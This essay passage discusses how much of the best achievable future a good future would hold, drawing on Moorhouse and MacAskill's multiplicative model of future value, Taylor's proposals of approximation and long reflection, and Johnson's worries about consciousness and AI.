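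Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how much of the best achievable value a good future would contain. They give near-term extinction a value of 0 and a *best feasible future*, roughly one in which things go exceptionally well, a value of 1. They value futures in between by comparing them with gambles between these two outcomes. For example, a future is worth more than 0.5 only if it is better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

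Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, with peace, a restored Earth and very little suffering among animals or digital beings. Most people would surely prefer it to the coin toss. Moorhouse and MacAskill are inclined to agree, but they conclude that this preference is probably mistaken, because the future could lose most of its potential value through a single moral flaw. Many of their examples concern digital beings. People might own these beings as they own software today, and treat them much worse than they should. Or people might give them votes, and if human values are what matters, the future could lose nearly all its value once digital voters outnumbered everyone else.

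Their simplest model treats the value of the future as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth 1/2^5, or about 0.03. A future better than 75 per cent of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9 per cent is worth about 0.48. One of the factors would plausibly be whether people choose the right physical systems to fill the universe with. If they got everything else right but chose systems that felt nothing, the product would be close to zero.

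This conclusion is stronger on some moral views than on others. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Other views put an upper limit on how much good humanity can add. On the version Moorhouse and MacAskill find most natural, we add up the good things and the bad things separately, and each total has its own limit. If one happy star system gets halfway to the limit for good things, one miserable star system gets halfway to the limit for bad things. A civilisation spread over every star we can reach would then lose half of the achievable value if one part in 10^22 of its resources produced suffering. A planner with this view would have to worry about any computation that might count as pain, however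 small.

They find that a future counts as nearly ideal much more easily under one kind of view, which limits the value of the difference humanity can make and subtracts bad things from good things before applying the limit. But this view has an odd consequence. If a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of equal happiness cancel out, adding one utopia around a single star produces a nearly ideal future.

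All these calculations assume a moral view that ranks every pair of prospects. A computationalist who accepts several interpretations has no such ranking, so she can't say what fraction of the best future a plan achieves. A universe full of X is worth 1 under one criterion and 0, or worse, under the other. She could treat the choice of criterion as moral uncertainty and average over the criteria, but Moorhouse and MacAskill show that the result depends heavily on how she compares the scales. They compare an option that has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia with one that has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future but a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If extinction is worth 0 and the best future 1 on every view, the safer option is far better. Another method, which compares the views in pairs according to what they agree on, makes the riskier option look far better.

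*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025; finm is Moorhouse's username) summarised the essay for a wider audience. Shulman objected in the comments that if the value of the future is a product of many fragile factors, many of them will go wrong whatever we do. We might raise the value from 10^−10 to 10^−9 of the best future's value, far less than we could gain in a world that was already likely to get things right. MacAskill agreed that this would be true with a hundred factors, but not necessarily with five. He also thought people might be able to improve all the factors together.

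*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* makes the separate criticism that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures that are worse than nothing. This matters a great deal for hedonium, because if people got four factors nearly right but misread the sign of the reward signal, the product would be close to −1. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explained that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely. He also warned against treating a future with a small fraction of the best possible value as worthless. The joy and freedom in a common-sense utopia would be real, even if people could have achieved vastly more.

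### Approximation and painting

Taylor thought it would take practically infinite effort to complete the list of computations we care about. But she expected approximations to capture much of the moral value.

Taylor thought that if human ethics is partly aesthetic, designing a good *light cone* (the part of the universe we can affect) must be at least as hard as making a good painting. Her comparison suggests that planners could start with friendships, cities and lives, as a painter starts with objects, and leave the quarks until later.

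Whether approximations capture much of the value depends on what the planners build. Criteria 1 and 2 agree perfectly about human-like minds, so a planner who builds those loses no value by using the wrong criterion. But if she builds X and criterion 2 is correct, she loses all of it. Someone who stays close to familiar minds can therefore rely on approximate judgements. By Moorhouse's reasoning the result could be wonderful, but on the views that Moorhouse and MacAskill find most plausible, it would also be a tiny fraction of what was possible. Taylor's answer is therefore a good one for people who want a very good universe, though it won't satisfy anyone who insists on the best.

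### Leaving it to reflection

Taylor's other answer is that nobody should try to fill the universe yet. She argues that if we lived under the wrong moral theory for 100 years, then found the right one and followed it for the rest of time, we would lose a great deal but not most of the future. If civilisation lasted a billion years, the mistake would affect one ten-millionth of it. She thinks moral error becomes an existential catastrophe only if people fail to put a process of reflection they trust in charge of the far future.

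She adds that we need such a process whichever moral theory we adopt. Even if we accept that we should help all minds, we still have to work out which minds exist, and that would take much more thought. If we have to rely on reflection for that, we might as well use the same process to decide between moral theories. As a starting point, she suggests a temporary world government, roughly federal and democratic, with central control of potentially destructive technologies. It would consider how voters would judge a question if they thought about it for longer. She expected proposals of this kind to help people coordinate sooner than research on consciousness would, because even a simple theory of consciousness would leave out most of what people want.

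The five-factor model gives some support to this plan. If a single process settled all five questions, the factors would tend to rise and fall together. In the extreme case where they are always equal, the average value of the future rises from 1/32 to 1/6, although no factor is better on average. The chance of achieving more than half of the possible value rises from less than 0.1 per cent to about 13 per cent. But if the process went wrong, it could get all five questions wrong at once.

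One of Johnson's reasons not to wait was that an AI's understanding of the world and of ethics might depend on its creators' metaphysics in a way that makes mistakes hard to correct later. Any reflection would then start from those mistakes. Taylor first thought the probability of this was low, but later decided it wasn't *very* low.

He also worried about cooperation between organisations that want to make AI safe. They can reasonably believe they share a purpose while the technology is far off, but small differences between them may become very large as it approaches. He expected the question of mapping computations to physics to have only modest implications for the research Taylor's institute was doing in 2016, but to matter more once researchers moved from building an AI that people could align with their values to deciding which values to give it.

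His most serious worry was that consciousness might disappear without anyone noticing. If value requires experience and nobody can define experience, a competitive society might gradually replace conscious beings with more efficient systems that feel nothing. Johnson quotes Bostrom's description of a future full of economic miracles with nobody there to benefit. This is a problem for Taylor's plan because the people doing the reflecting might be among those replaced, and their successors could keep publishing moral philosophy without being conscious.

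One commenter on the LessWrong version of *How hard to achieve is eutopia* argued that moral philosophy can wait, because if well-intentioned people control an AI that does what they want, a long period of reflection will provide the answers. (MacAskill replied that the questions matter now, though he was unsure how much progress anyone could make.) The commenter then suggested that the best future might be a universe of computronium, simulating minds that each live in their own fantasy world. That suggestion assumes simulated minds can be happy, which is one of the questions he meant to postpone. If Johnson or Lerchner is right about computers, that universe might contain almost no happiness.

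Taylor's plan can still work if reflection comes before any large and irreversible construction. But she also considered that people might fail to put reflection in control, in which case it would be useful to be able to compare the remaining possible universes and pick one with less horrific suffering or more happiness. She thought telling them apart would very likely be as hard as the whole problem of aligning AI. She would not have prioritized this research herself, but she accepted that settling moral questions earlier might reduce the risk.
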